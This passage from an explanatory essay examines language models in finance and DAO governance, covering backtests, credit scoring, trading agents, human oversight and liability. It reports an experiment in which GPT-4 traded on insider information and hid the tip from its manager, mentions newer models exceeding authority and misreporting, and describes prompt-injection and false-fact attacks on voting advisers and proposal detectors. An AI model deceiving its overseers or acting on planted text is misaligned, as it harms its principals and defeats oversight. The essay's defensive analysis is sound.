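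A model can look skilled in a backtest if it has memorised even a few of the outcomes. If it has memorised whether 10 per cent of the shares rose or fell and guesses the rest at random, it will be right about all of the first group and half of the others, or 55 per cent overall. That is almost exactly the accuracy of the simple prompt in the Spanish test, where the models could not have memorised the answers.

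Telling the model to ignore later events is unreliable, since nobody can check which information influenced its choice. Testing only on dates after the developer's stated training cutoff is better, but *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites cases in which models had information about events after that date. According to the same paper, a model can also find the answers through web search, or in an old article that its publisher has since updated.

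*FinCutBench* (2026) lists three remedies that researchers have tried: training models only on text from before a chosen date, reducing the influence of remembered outcomes when the model answers, and testing models live. Date-limited training is the cleanest way to use historical data, but the resulting model isn't the one an investor would use today. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) uses programs to check each agent's data and backtest for anything from after the cutoff, and fails any run that contains it. It also cites evidence that short test periods exaggerate the performance of language-model strategies, so both memory and luck can inflate a backtest's results.

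### Credit decisions

Lenders have used statistical models to score borrowers for decades, and they can keep using these models alongside a language model. In *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026), an agent system sends a reviewer's questions to the right tool, such as a search of the lending policy, while a conventional model built from decision trees estimates the risk of default. The agent system can't change the estimate, and a person makes the lending decision.

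Tiwari trained the risk model on loans made through the American company Lending Club between 2007 and 2016, then tested it on 56,311 loans from 2018. It flagged 65 per cent of the borrowers who went on to default. It also flagged 34 per cent of those who repaid. Because most borrowers repaid, only 26 per cent of its warnings were correct.

The model's overall accuracy was 65 per cent, while a program that approved everyone would have scored 84 per cent. As with suspicious transactions, accuracy is the wrong measure. Refusing every applicant the model flagged would have avoided 5,749 defaults and turned away 16,342 good borrowers. The lender would come out ahead if an average default costs it more than 2.8 times what it earns from a repaid loan. This is quite plausible, so a lender could profit from a model that wrongly refuses a third of its good applicants.

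The model's predicted probabilities were only slightly informative. Tiwari measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, so lower is better. The model scored 0.127. Giving every borrower the average default rate would have scored 0.133, so the model reduced the error by about 4 per cent.

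The test may also differ from real applications. The model's most influential input was the interest rate, which already reflects the lender's own view of the borrower's risk. Tiwari also excluded loans that people were still repaying, so many of the remaining 2018 loans had probably ended early.

There is much less evidence for the agent component. It sent 43 of 45 sample questions to the right tool, and Tiwari tested the complete workflow on a single applicant. No human reviewers took part, so the study can't show whether the extra information would help reviewers find the good borrowers among those flagged.

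Tiwari compared the model's performance across groups defined by employment length, home ownership, loan term and income verification, and says this was not a fairness assessment. Testing for unequal treatment requires applications that are identical except for a characteristic such as race. Bowen, Price and colleagues did this in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (2024), changing the stated race and credit score on real mortgage applications. Models from three companies recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in rates.

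Those models are old, and Choukhmane and colleagues found that adding a racial label barely changed GPT-5.2's investment advice. They tested investment advice rather than lending decisions, so a lender would have to run the test on its own system. Removing race from the application would not rule out racial bias, because other details, such as an address, can reveal an applicant's race.

A lender that lets a model decide won't discover unfair refusals from its own records, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. The lender could approve a random sample of applicants the model would refuse and see how many repay, though it would have to accept some extra defaults.

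### When the model places the trade

A model that trades must make decisions that an adviser can leave to the client, such as when to trade and how much to buy. Azhang says that the models in Alpha Arena mistimed trades, misjudged their size and traded too often. In the contest where models could see their rivals' results, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. If each trade involves a tenth of the account and costs 0.05 per cent of the amount traded, Qwen's trades would cost about 7 per cent of its capital and Grok's less than 1 per cent.

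Ordinary inconsistency also becomes expensive when an agent trades on a model's advice. Someone who asks GPT-5.2 once won't see that a second answer would have been different, but an agent that repeats the question each month and adjusts the portfolio to match will trade on those differences. With a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, two answers to the same question differ by about 7 points on average. On a $100,000 portfolio, the agent would buy or sell about $7,000 of shares a month when nothing had changed. Limits like Pishehvar's would cap individual orders but allow many of these trades.

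An agent may also break rules to reach its target. In 2023 Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn tested this with GPT-4 in *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. GPT-4 managed a simulated portfolio for a struggling company, and its manager wanted better results. A colleague then passed on a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it often bought the shares anyway. When it reported the trade to its manager, it usually hid the tip and gave an innocent reason such as market trends.

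The researchers designed the situation to tempt the model, so the experiment can't show how often a trading agent would do this in ordinary work. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reused the scenario and found that Llama 3.3 70B also concealed insider trading. They aimed to detect deception from the model's internal activity, not to measure how common it is. Neither study shows how often current models do this, but OpenAI's findings about GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that newer models can still exceed their authority and misreport what they have done.

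Requiring a person to approve each trade would have helped in GPT-4's case only if that person had learned about the tip. A manager who received the recommendation with the same innocent explanation might have approved it and placed the illegal trade without knowing the real reason for it.

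## Whether models can be manipulated through what they read

GPT-4 misled its manager in that experiment, but outsiders can also mislead a model through the documents it reads. Many of these documents come from people who want a particular answer. A supplier who sends an invoice wants payment, a client who uploads identity documents wants an account, and a DAO member who writes a proposal usually wants it to pass.

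The author of a DAO proposal has unusual influence. Balietti and colleagues compare the author to a company's management, which chooses the options and their wording, to a proxy adviser, who can publicly recommend one, and to a large shareholder, who can vote for it. Voters have much less reason to study the proposal carefully. Levine (2026), in *The AI Will Vote the Shares*, notes that an investor with a diversified portfolio faces hundreds of shareholder votes a year, almost none of which matter to them economically. That is a good reason to leave the reading to a model, and an author who knows this can spend weeks preparing a document for that model.

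Prompt injection is text that someone adds to material to change the behavior of a model that reads it. The text may be an instruction to the model or only a false claim.

### Hall's two advisers

Hall tried this on himself in early 2026 with a personal voting delegate based on Claude Opus 4.5, which he describes in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*. He first worked with Claude on a statement of his views on corporate governance, including a preference for transparency and a dislike of proposals that put ideology before evidence. He then deliberately chose a difficult test, a proposal by Microsoft shareholders for a report on the risks the company's AI poses to human rights. The delegate recommended voting against the proposal, for reasons that Hall recognised as his own.

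Hall then altered the proposal's text in a way that a human reader would not notice. The proposal still asked Microsoft for the same report, but the delegate recommended voting in favour. Hall says advanced models now often detect this kind of change and object to it, but sometimes they don't.

Hall's second adviser agreed with ISS on more than 90 per cent of 35 real proposals, although small changes to its instructions shifted that rate. It was much harder to sway than a model without the ISS principles, which suggests that a detailed voting policy gives some protection. But Hall still got it to reverse its recommendation on one proposal, which asked Disney for a quantitative report on its diversity programmes. ISS opposed the real proposal, as did the adviser until Hall added a section to the text. He concedes that the addition would look out of place in a genuine shareholder proposal.

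This is one researcher's demonstration. Hall reports one reversal for each adviser and doesn't say how many changes he tried, so the experiment gives no success rate. He published it as a blog post from his research group, Free Systems. According to *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy* (Gilson, 2026), the group works quickly to inform AI companies and governments. Hall also discloses consulting income from a16z crypto, a venture fund that invests in blockchain projects, and from Meta, which develops its own AI models.

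The experiment shows that agreement on honest proposals is a poor guide to how an adviser will handle dishonest ones. Hall thinks his delegate changed its mind because it believed false claims about who supported the proposal. He recommends instructing such systems to focus on what a proposal would require the company to do.

### False facts and planted orders

Larger tests support Hall's diagnosis. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn source documents into records such as chemical hazard summaries, customs entries and checks on suppliers' offers. Of 3,000 attempts to manipulate the results, 65.1 per cent succeeded. The rate was 57 per cent when the manipulation was in the source document, the part a supplier controls.

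Three small open models failed in 84 to 90 per cent of attempts, and GPT-4o, from 2024, failed in 56 per cent. The best model, a version of Claude Sonnet, failed in 10.7 per cent. (The paper calls it Claude 4.6 Sonnet in one place and Claude Sonnet 5 in others, so it is unclear which version the researchers tested.) The Claude model never obeyed an order to override its original instructions, but it accepted false facts 45 per cent of the time. GPT-4o accepted them every time. A company that tested the Claude model only with override orders would have thought it completely safe.

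Even a low success rate for attacks may offer little protection, because an attacker can test several versions of a document privately and submit one that works. If each version had an independent 10.7 per cent chance of fooling the model, an attacker who tried ten would have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one that succeeded. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one will tend to resist similar ones, so the true figure is probably lower.

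Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, found the same pattern in trading. They recorded about 10,000 decisions on 15 American shares, mostly by an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. Planted instructions changed that agent's decisions 14 per cent of the time, and false news changed them 62 per cent of the time. GPT-4o resisted some kinds of false information completely, but invented reports of events changed its decisions 93 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 did no better.

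These figures include any change in what the agent bought or sold, including the quantity, whether or not it benefited the attacker. An agent that trades on news is also supposed to react to reports of important events. Its mistake was not checking whether the report was true. People and conventional trading programs have made the same mistake. In 2013, a false report from the Associated Press's hijacked Twitter account caused the S&P 500 to lose about $136 billion in value within three minutes.

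Having several agents debate the decision helped little, and false information still succeeded 74 per cent of the time. Arranging the agents in a hierarchy reduced the figure to 9 per cent. So asking more models isn't enough by itself when they all read the same false report.

*Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a trial of 20 episodes in which current Claude models operating a wallet resisted most attempts to misdirect them, but did not resist requests that looked legitimate.

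### When the text and the code differ

A DAO proposal can deceive its readers even if its text contains no trick aimed at a model. Voters read a description, but the blockchain executes the attached code, and nothing forces the two to match. *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines a description-execution mismatch as code that does something inconsistent with what a voter would reasonably expect from the description.

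Members of a DAO called Pepe Cash approved a proposal to move about 4 trillion tokens to the organisation's marketing wallet, but the code sent 12.6 trillion to an address the proposer controlled. Another DAO, Aggregated Finance, passed a proposal whose entire description was a single letter, and it paid out 90 ETH, the currency of Ethereum. The human voters in both cases didn't check the code, so nobody needed to fool a model.

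Suppose two proposals to fund the wallet have identical text, but the code in one pays the developers and the code in the other pays a thief. A delegate or model that reads only the text has no basis for voting differently on the two. A more capable model would do no better, because the information it needs isn't in the text. Even the forum comments and past votes that Capponi and colleagues gave their voting agent would not reliably show what the code does.

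Cai and colleagues found that mismatches played a central part in 26 of 33 documented attacks on DAOs since 2016, with losses of about $201 million. If the 26 include the attack on Beanstalk, which took $182 million, most of that money was lost in a vote that the attacker won with borrowed tokens, so other voters might not have saved it by reading more carefully.

To find out what the code would do, their detector copies the state of the blockchain just after someone submits a proposal, then simulates the vote, the waiting period and the execution. This produces a list of actions, such as a payment or a change of administrator, while members can still reject the real proposal. A language model then has to find the words in the description that justify each action. For dangerous actions, the description must give an address, an amount or a named operation.

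Two experts labelled 3,864 past proposals by hand and found mismatches in 893 of them. The detector's recall was 98.3 per cent and its precision 81.7 per cent, so it missed about 15 of the 893 and raised about 200 false alarms. Many of the false alarms were honest proposals with vague descriptions. Checking a proposal five times with GPT-4o cost about eight cents.

The wording of the question mattered more than the choice of model. The researchers gave eight models the description and the list of actions for each of 144 proposals. When they asked only whether the code did anything malicious or hidden, the models found between 35 and 79 per cent of the mismatches between description and actions. When the models had to justify each action separately, they found between 83 and 99 per cent. Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, went from 35 to 86 per cent. A DAO that only asks a current model whether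 a proposal looks safe could miss most of the dangerous ones, even if it shows the model what the code will do.

The researchers also scanned 10,190 executed proposals from 358 DAOs on Ethereum and could simulate 89 per cent of them. The detector flagged 671 proposals. The researchers reviewed these by hand, confirmed 544 mismatches and judged 69 of them clearly malicious. The other 475 were careless, and in some cases the proposer had written almost nothing. Careless descriptions also help attackers, because voters get used to approving proposals they can't check. The detector flagged less than 7 per cent of proposals in this scan, whereas the experts had found mismatches in 23 per cent of the labelled set. The scanned proposals may have been better written, or the detector may have missed more of the mismatches.

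An attacker can try to manipulate the detector too. Instructions planted in the descriptions made an unprotected version approve up to 60 per cent of malicious proposals. After Cai and colleagues set it up to treat the description only as material to examine, one attempt succeeded. They report this as 4 per cent, which implies a test of only about 25 proposals. Separately, they had GPT-4o rewrite malicious descriptions to get past the detector. About 20 per cent of attempts succeeded when GPT-4o was given the detector's general method, and about 30 per cent when it was given the exact instructions. A stronger model might succeed more often.

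The detector's main strength is that it compares the author's words with evidence the author didn't write. But a simulation only shows what the code would do when the check is run, and circumstances can change before execution. Ghosh found that a model reviewer approved one type of harmful transaction in two of five cases without a preview, and in all five after seeing a clean-looking preview.

A proposal can still be bad when its text matches its code. The wallet proposal to pay the developers $2 million passes the check if the code pays them that amount, even if they abandoned their last project. Cai and colleagues recommend using the detector to choose which proposals people should examine before execution, but not letting it accept or reject proposals by itself.

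### Manipulated summaries

In his doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) tested how much one dishonest participant could influence a model's summary of a discussion. He used opinions from a 2023 British experiment in which groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether Scotland should leave the United Kingdom. Seven small models wrote statements of each group's consensus. He then replaced one person's opinion with manipulative text and checked whether the statement still took the same position.

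Groups without a clear view were the easiest to misrepresent. Manipulation towards agreement changed 79 per cent of ambiguous statements and 58 per cent of disagreeing statements to agreement. Manipulation towards disagreement changed 49 per cent of ambiguous statements and 35 per cent of agreeing statements to disagreement. This weakness is especially serious for a DAO, because a misleading summary can change the outcome most easily when members are evenly divided.

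A set of defences reduced the share of changed positions from 57.9 to 20.2 per cent in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The first defence, which deleted more than 99 per cent of the manipulative texts, reduced the share only to 47.7 per cent by itself. Much of the error therefore seems to come from the model's difficulty working out what the majority thought, even without manipulation. The largest improvement came from training the model to count the opinions on each side before writing. The full set of defences also changed the position of about 15 per cent of statements when there was no attack.

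These were small models, and stronger ones may summarise a forum much more accurately. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that attackers can study any published detector and write text to get past it, so a high detection rate in a test doesn't guarantee protection later.

### What a person can still catch

Hall's experiment is a good argument for advisory use. His delegate recommended a vote he disagreed with, but it couldn't cast that vote, whereas an autonomous agent would have.

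But Hall already had an opinion of the Microsoft proposal and knew he had altered it. Someone who had never opened the proposal would have relied on the recommendation alone. Whether a person can stop a manipulated decision depends on what they look at and the kind of deception.

| Deception | Person reads only the model's summary | Person reads the proposal | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
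| Text that affects the model but that people don't notice | Probably misled | Can judge the real request | Comparing the summary with the proposal |
| A false fact in the proposal | Probably misled | May also be misled | An independent source |
| Code that doesn't match the description | Probably misled | Also misled | A simulation of the code |

Reading the original therefore defends well against the change that fooled Hall's delegate, but it would not have helped the Pepe Cash voters, who needed to see where the code would send the money. A DAO could show the simulated payments next to the model's summary, in a list produced by ordinary software so that the proposal's author cannot influence how it reads. A delegate who saw an unfamiliar address in the list could ask about it before voting, without having to understand the code.

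This fits Gudiño-Rosero's recommendation that people should control how such systems are built and how they interpret information, as well as approve the final output. Members could decide which sources a voting adviser must consult and which facts it must show, such as the recipient of every payment. These choices would protect even a delegate who has little time to read, although they couldn't make the delegate look at what the adviser shows.

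A misleading proposal can't make an agent with a fixed spending limit lose more than that limit, but a delegate who trusts a manipulated summary could vote to give away the full $2 million.

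## Whether human review catches the errors

That delegate would still have made the decision, and the DAO could truthfully say that a person was in charge. Many rules on automated decisions require little more than this. Ben Green (2021) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such rules give little protection, because people are bad at telling when an algorithm is wrong.

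### A person in charge in name only

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the European Union's data protection law does. Another 14 stress that officials may still overrule the algorithm, and the remaining seven require human input to be "meaningful".

An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee click "approve". Green argues that giving the employee real discretion doesn't solve the problem either, because people often overrule an algorithm when it is right and follow it when it is wrong. He cites evidence that American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

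Under rules that call for meaningful input, reviewers are usually expected to be free to disagree, understand how the algorithm works and consider all the relevant information. The judges were already free to disagree. As for understanding, Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust a recommendation more, even when it was wrong. Other studies found that automation bias, the tendency to defer to machines, persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to check the machines.

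Green argues that review is difficult because an agency adopts an algorithm to predict better than its staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. That can be harder than making the prediction themselves.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a commercial score of how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court upheld the sentence in that case because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless unless it can change sentences, and that if it does change them, it has to be good enough to justify that influence.

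He thinks that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify the choice in writing, produce evidence that the planned human review works, and win public approval. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it, but he doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone. A DAO that adopted this standard would have to find out how often delegates notice a bad recommendation before it could rely on them to confirm each vote.

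Green's evidence comes mainly from risk scores, facial recognition and similar tools, and it predates ChatGPT. He also mentions a contrary study, in which child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so human reviewers can sometimes catch them.

### When people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly evidence about advisory use. In October 2026, the same researchers released a second analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers generative AI.

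The table gives the average differences in performance, measured in standard deviations. A negative figure means that the combination did worse.

| Analysis | Evidence | Combination compared with people alone | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI | +0.64 | −0.23 |
| 2026 | 420 papers on generative AI | +0.53 | −0.35 |

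AI advice usually helps people, but on average a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two would alone. Generative AI has not changed this pattern so far.

In the 2024 analysis, people and AI working together beat people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 when the AI was better. One study in the analysis used the same set-up for different tasks. In identifying birds from photographs, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent.

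With the birds, people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent. With the hotel reviews, people changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The hotel review results fit Green's account of why oversight fails, but the bird results are evidence against his remedy. The AI got more than a quarter of the bird photographs wrong, which makes it a poor choice to work alone, but it made people considerably more accurate. An inaccurate AI can therefore be a useful adviser to someone who knows the subject.

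The evidence on explanations is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's reasons or its confidence made no significant difference. In *AutoAnalysis*, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways.

Both analyses measure average performance, which is a poor guide where a single error could be ruinous. The newer analysis also bases its comparison with the better of the human or the AI alone on only 171 of its 1,955 measurements, because few of the studies tested the AI alone. Its researchers used AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers, and checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage.

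For the wallet grant, much depends on whether the delegate or the model judges grants better. Nobody appears to have compared their judgments with what funded teams later delivered.

### Following good and bad advice alike

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The 1,411 participants were professionals who make lending and hiring decisions, and they worked in banking or human resources in Italy and Germany.

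Members of the public had already acted as the applicants. To simulate work, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To simulate a loan, they received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and chose how much to return to the lender. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants, with details such as age, income and interview score, and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen behaved in these tasks.

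About a third of the professionals had no help. Another third saw grades from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. Those who worked without AI tended to favour women, those with the fair AI showed no preference, and those with the discriminatory AI tended to favour men.

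*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that people trusted the AI too little, even though the result looks like automation bias. The professionals ignored much of the AI's advice but still picked up its bias. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but they earned no more with it than without it.

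A reviewer who often overrules a model is therefore not necessarily a good one. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer overrules one in five of them regardless of whether the model is right. Together they will be right

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent

of the time. A reviewer who approved everything without reading it would have left the figure at 90 per cent. To improve on the model, a reviewer has to overrule its wrong answers much more often than its right ones.

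The Joint Research Centre's AI was a conventional statistical model that gave its users grades rather than written arguments. People may defer more to other systems. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which people choosing candidates to interview adopted the bias in the suggestions they received. When Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, the professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

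### Legal and financial advice

A language model can also argue persuasively for a wrong answer. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the United Kingdom 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property, each with advice from either a lawyer or GPT-4o. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

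Fifty people who didn't know who wrote the advice rated the model's 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. In a second experiment with 78 people, the gap was smaller, 7.08 to 6.82. Another fifty people who did know rated the two about equally. Labelling the advice might therefore remove the preference, but the evidence is weak.

In a third experiment, 110 people guessed which advice came from a model and did better than chance. But people could recognise a model's style without recognising its mistakes. In one problem, the council had rejected a coloured metal fence, and GPT-4o advised the owner to comply. The lawyer wrote that the rules limit a fence's height but not its colour or material, and that a fence that meets them needs no planning permission unless the house is listed or in a protected area. A homeowner would need to know some planning law to choose between these answers.

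Schneiders and colleagues measured how confident people said they were, not what they would do. They also didn't grade the advice for accuracy, so preferring the model's version was not always a mistake. Still, the experiments add to the doubts about relying on a client's approval, which Garfield.Law partly does.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) found a similar difficulty among investors, who could not necessarily tell when a model's advice was bad. Personalised advice could improve their choices if the model had correctly identified their preferences, but it steered them towards the wrong assets if the model had not. The model's assigned personality also affected how investors saw it, which could lead them to trust a worse adviser more.

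In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension portfolios, participants changed their choices substantially after receiving AI advice. The changes mainly affected how much risk they took, and did not reliably improve their returns for a given level of risk. Someone who moves from 30 to 60 per cent in shares, with the rest in a safe investment, doubles both the return they can expect above the safe investment and the size of the swings. This may be right for a person who held too few shares, but they can only judge that if they understand their own needs.

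Many people may soon have to make this judgement. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) cite a survey in which 43 per cent of 836 British retail investors said they would use AI when deciding where to invest. Expertise may not be enough either, since returns did not clearly improve when humans corrected the models' share scores in Spain.

### How often users approve

Some of the best figures on everyday review come from programming. Anthropic's agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval.

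Users who approve 97 per cent of commands may still be reviewing them carefully. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent of them, and someone who never reads them will approve 100 per cent. Rejected plans don't show how carefully users review commands either, because a user may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, and they have less reason to object to a routine command.

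Anthropic measured how often people notice a dangerous command by paying 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent refused it early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more requests. In an earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this loss of attention "approval fatigue".

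Auto mode, which replaces most requests with an automated check, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent). The testers caught only six that it would have allowed, so adding human review to the automated check would have raised the total only to 943.

Even a reviewer this weak can be worth paying for if an error would lose enough money. If the model is wrong 2 per cent of the time and a review costs $500, the earlier inequality implies that a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of errors is worth paying for when an error would lose more than about $184,000. For a tired reviewer who catches 5 per cent, the threshold is $500,000.

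Anthropic was testing its own product, and it used the results to justify giving its agent more autonomy. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user. Data from real use also favour auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. This evidence is less conclusive because Anthropic did not assign users to either mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

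Users have also been opting out of review. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without permission, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A delegate tired of confirming votes could do much the same by raising their agent's limit. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

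### Keeping review for doubtful cases

If routine requests wear people out, an organisation can show them only the doubtful ones. Auto mode works roughly this way. When it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. Manual approval resumes after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. But Anthropic's experiment measured how well the automated check blocks dangerous commands, not how well people judge the cases that reach them.

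HIIG, a German institute that studies the internet and society, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. That is plausible, but a case that is hard for a model may be just as hard for a person. The results on birds and hotel reviews suggest sending people the cases they judge better than the model does, which are not always the ones where the model is unsure. For example, a delegate who knows the wallet team's history should probably see all of that team's proposals, even when the agent is confident.

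Few experiments have tested a planned division of work. Only three of the 106 in the 2024 analysis gave people and AI separate parts of a task from the start. On average, these combinations beat the better of the people or the AI working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but the uncertainty ranges from −0.42 to 0.87, so dividing the work could make performance worse. *AutoAnalysis* found better results where people and AI divided the work. This is encouraging, but it is only a correlation, and splitting a task into parts is different from sorting cases by difficulty.

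### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers can also write down their own decision before they see the model's. Green cites two studies, from 2019 and 2021, as evidence that this can help people work with algorithms, and he calls for further evaluation. Neither study tested today's language models.

Suppose a model is right in 90 per cent of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer in 80 per cent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 26 per cent of cases, including 80 per cent of those the model gets wrong, but the model will be right in 69 per cent of the disagreements. A reviewer who always kept their first answer would therefore reduce accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent. Someone has to look at each disagreement again, with both sets of reasons, and decide which answer is wrong.

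Reviewers who must first reach a decision without help do much more work than in ordinary review. A delegate would have to read the whole wallet proposal, and many token holders don't even vote. The delegate's errors must also be independent of the model's, which is unlikely when both read the same misleading text.

### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known ones, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that this method can work, but it doesn't show that planted errors make reviewers more careful, because each tester saw only one and had no reason to expect it.

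Planted errors must do no harm if a reviewer misses them. Anthropic changed only the text that testers saw, so approving the dangerous command did not run it. A DAO could show its delegates a false recommendation without submitting anything to the voting contract. The planted errors should also be as subtle as real ones, because a payment to an unknown address is easier to notice than a budget that is 30 per cent too high. The test also has to include sound recommendations, since a reviewer who rejects everything will catch every planted error.

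Small organisations will get only a rough estimate of their detection rate. If a DAO plants 30 errors and its delegates catch 15, the true rate could be anywhere from about 32 to 68 per cent. But if they catch only one, the rate is almost certainly below 20 per cent, which is enough to show that the review needs to change.

The same test could help choose between other proposed improvements. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend giving reviewers data on their own performance and letting them explain why they overruled the AI. Green notes that some agencies already require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides, but says researchers still need to evaluate such measures. A bank could introduce one of these measures for a random half of its reviewers and compare how many planted errors each half catches and how many sound decisions each half blocks.

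## Who is responsible for the decision

Someone has to pay for any model errors that reviewers miss, and it can't be the model. Nobody can sue GPT-5, disbar it or collect damages from it. In *Flycatcher*, the judge ordered the lawyer who had relied on the software to pay.

The advice-only position has an advantage that doesn't depend on accuracy. If a person makes each decision, anyone harmed by one knows whom to blame. Someone who lets a model decide must find another person or organisation to answer for the result. An organisation that grants autonomy in steps could raise an agent's limit only as far as someone has agreed to cover its losses.

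### Firms, advisers and DAO members

In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

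The chatbot only advised, and Moffatt bought the ticket himself. Air Canada was still liable because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the answer accurate. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But if a firm's AI agent issued refunds by itself, the firm would probably find it even harder to deny responsibility for them.

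Investment advisers have a stricter duty. In the United States they are fiduciaries, so they must act in the client's best interest and base their advice on a reasonable understanding of the client's situation. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that this covers automated advisers. A firm that gave clients GPT-4o's portfolios would therefore be responsible for the model's failure to account for a client's age or need for cash. The duty also covers votes that an adviser casts with clients' shares, so JPMorgan is responsible for a bad vote even if it relied on Proxy IQ. A saver who asks ChatGPT directly may have no fiduciary. American law exempts publishers of general investment commentary from this duty, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot's personalized answers qualify.

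A DAO may have no company behind it, in which case responsibility may fall on its members. In 2021 the founders of a cryptocurrency trading platform transferred control of it from their company to what became Ooki DAO, hoping to put the platform beyond the reach of regulators. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the DAO and delivered the papers through its website's help chat and a forum post. In June 2023 a federal court in California held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and fined it $643,542. The DAO never defended itself, and the judgment did not order individual members to pay.

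In November 2024, another ruling from the same federal district went further toward making members liable. Andrew Samuels had sued after losing money on Lido DAO's tokens. Judge Vince Chhabria held that Lido could be a general partnership, which under California law exists when people run a business together for profit without registering it as something else. He held that three investment firms could be partners because they had allegedly taken part in Lido's governance, but he dismissed the claim against a fourth because Samuels had not alleged enough about its role. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and Samuels still had to prove his allegations.

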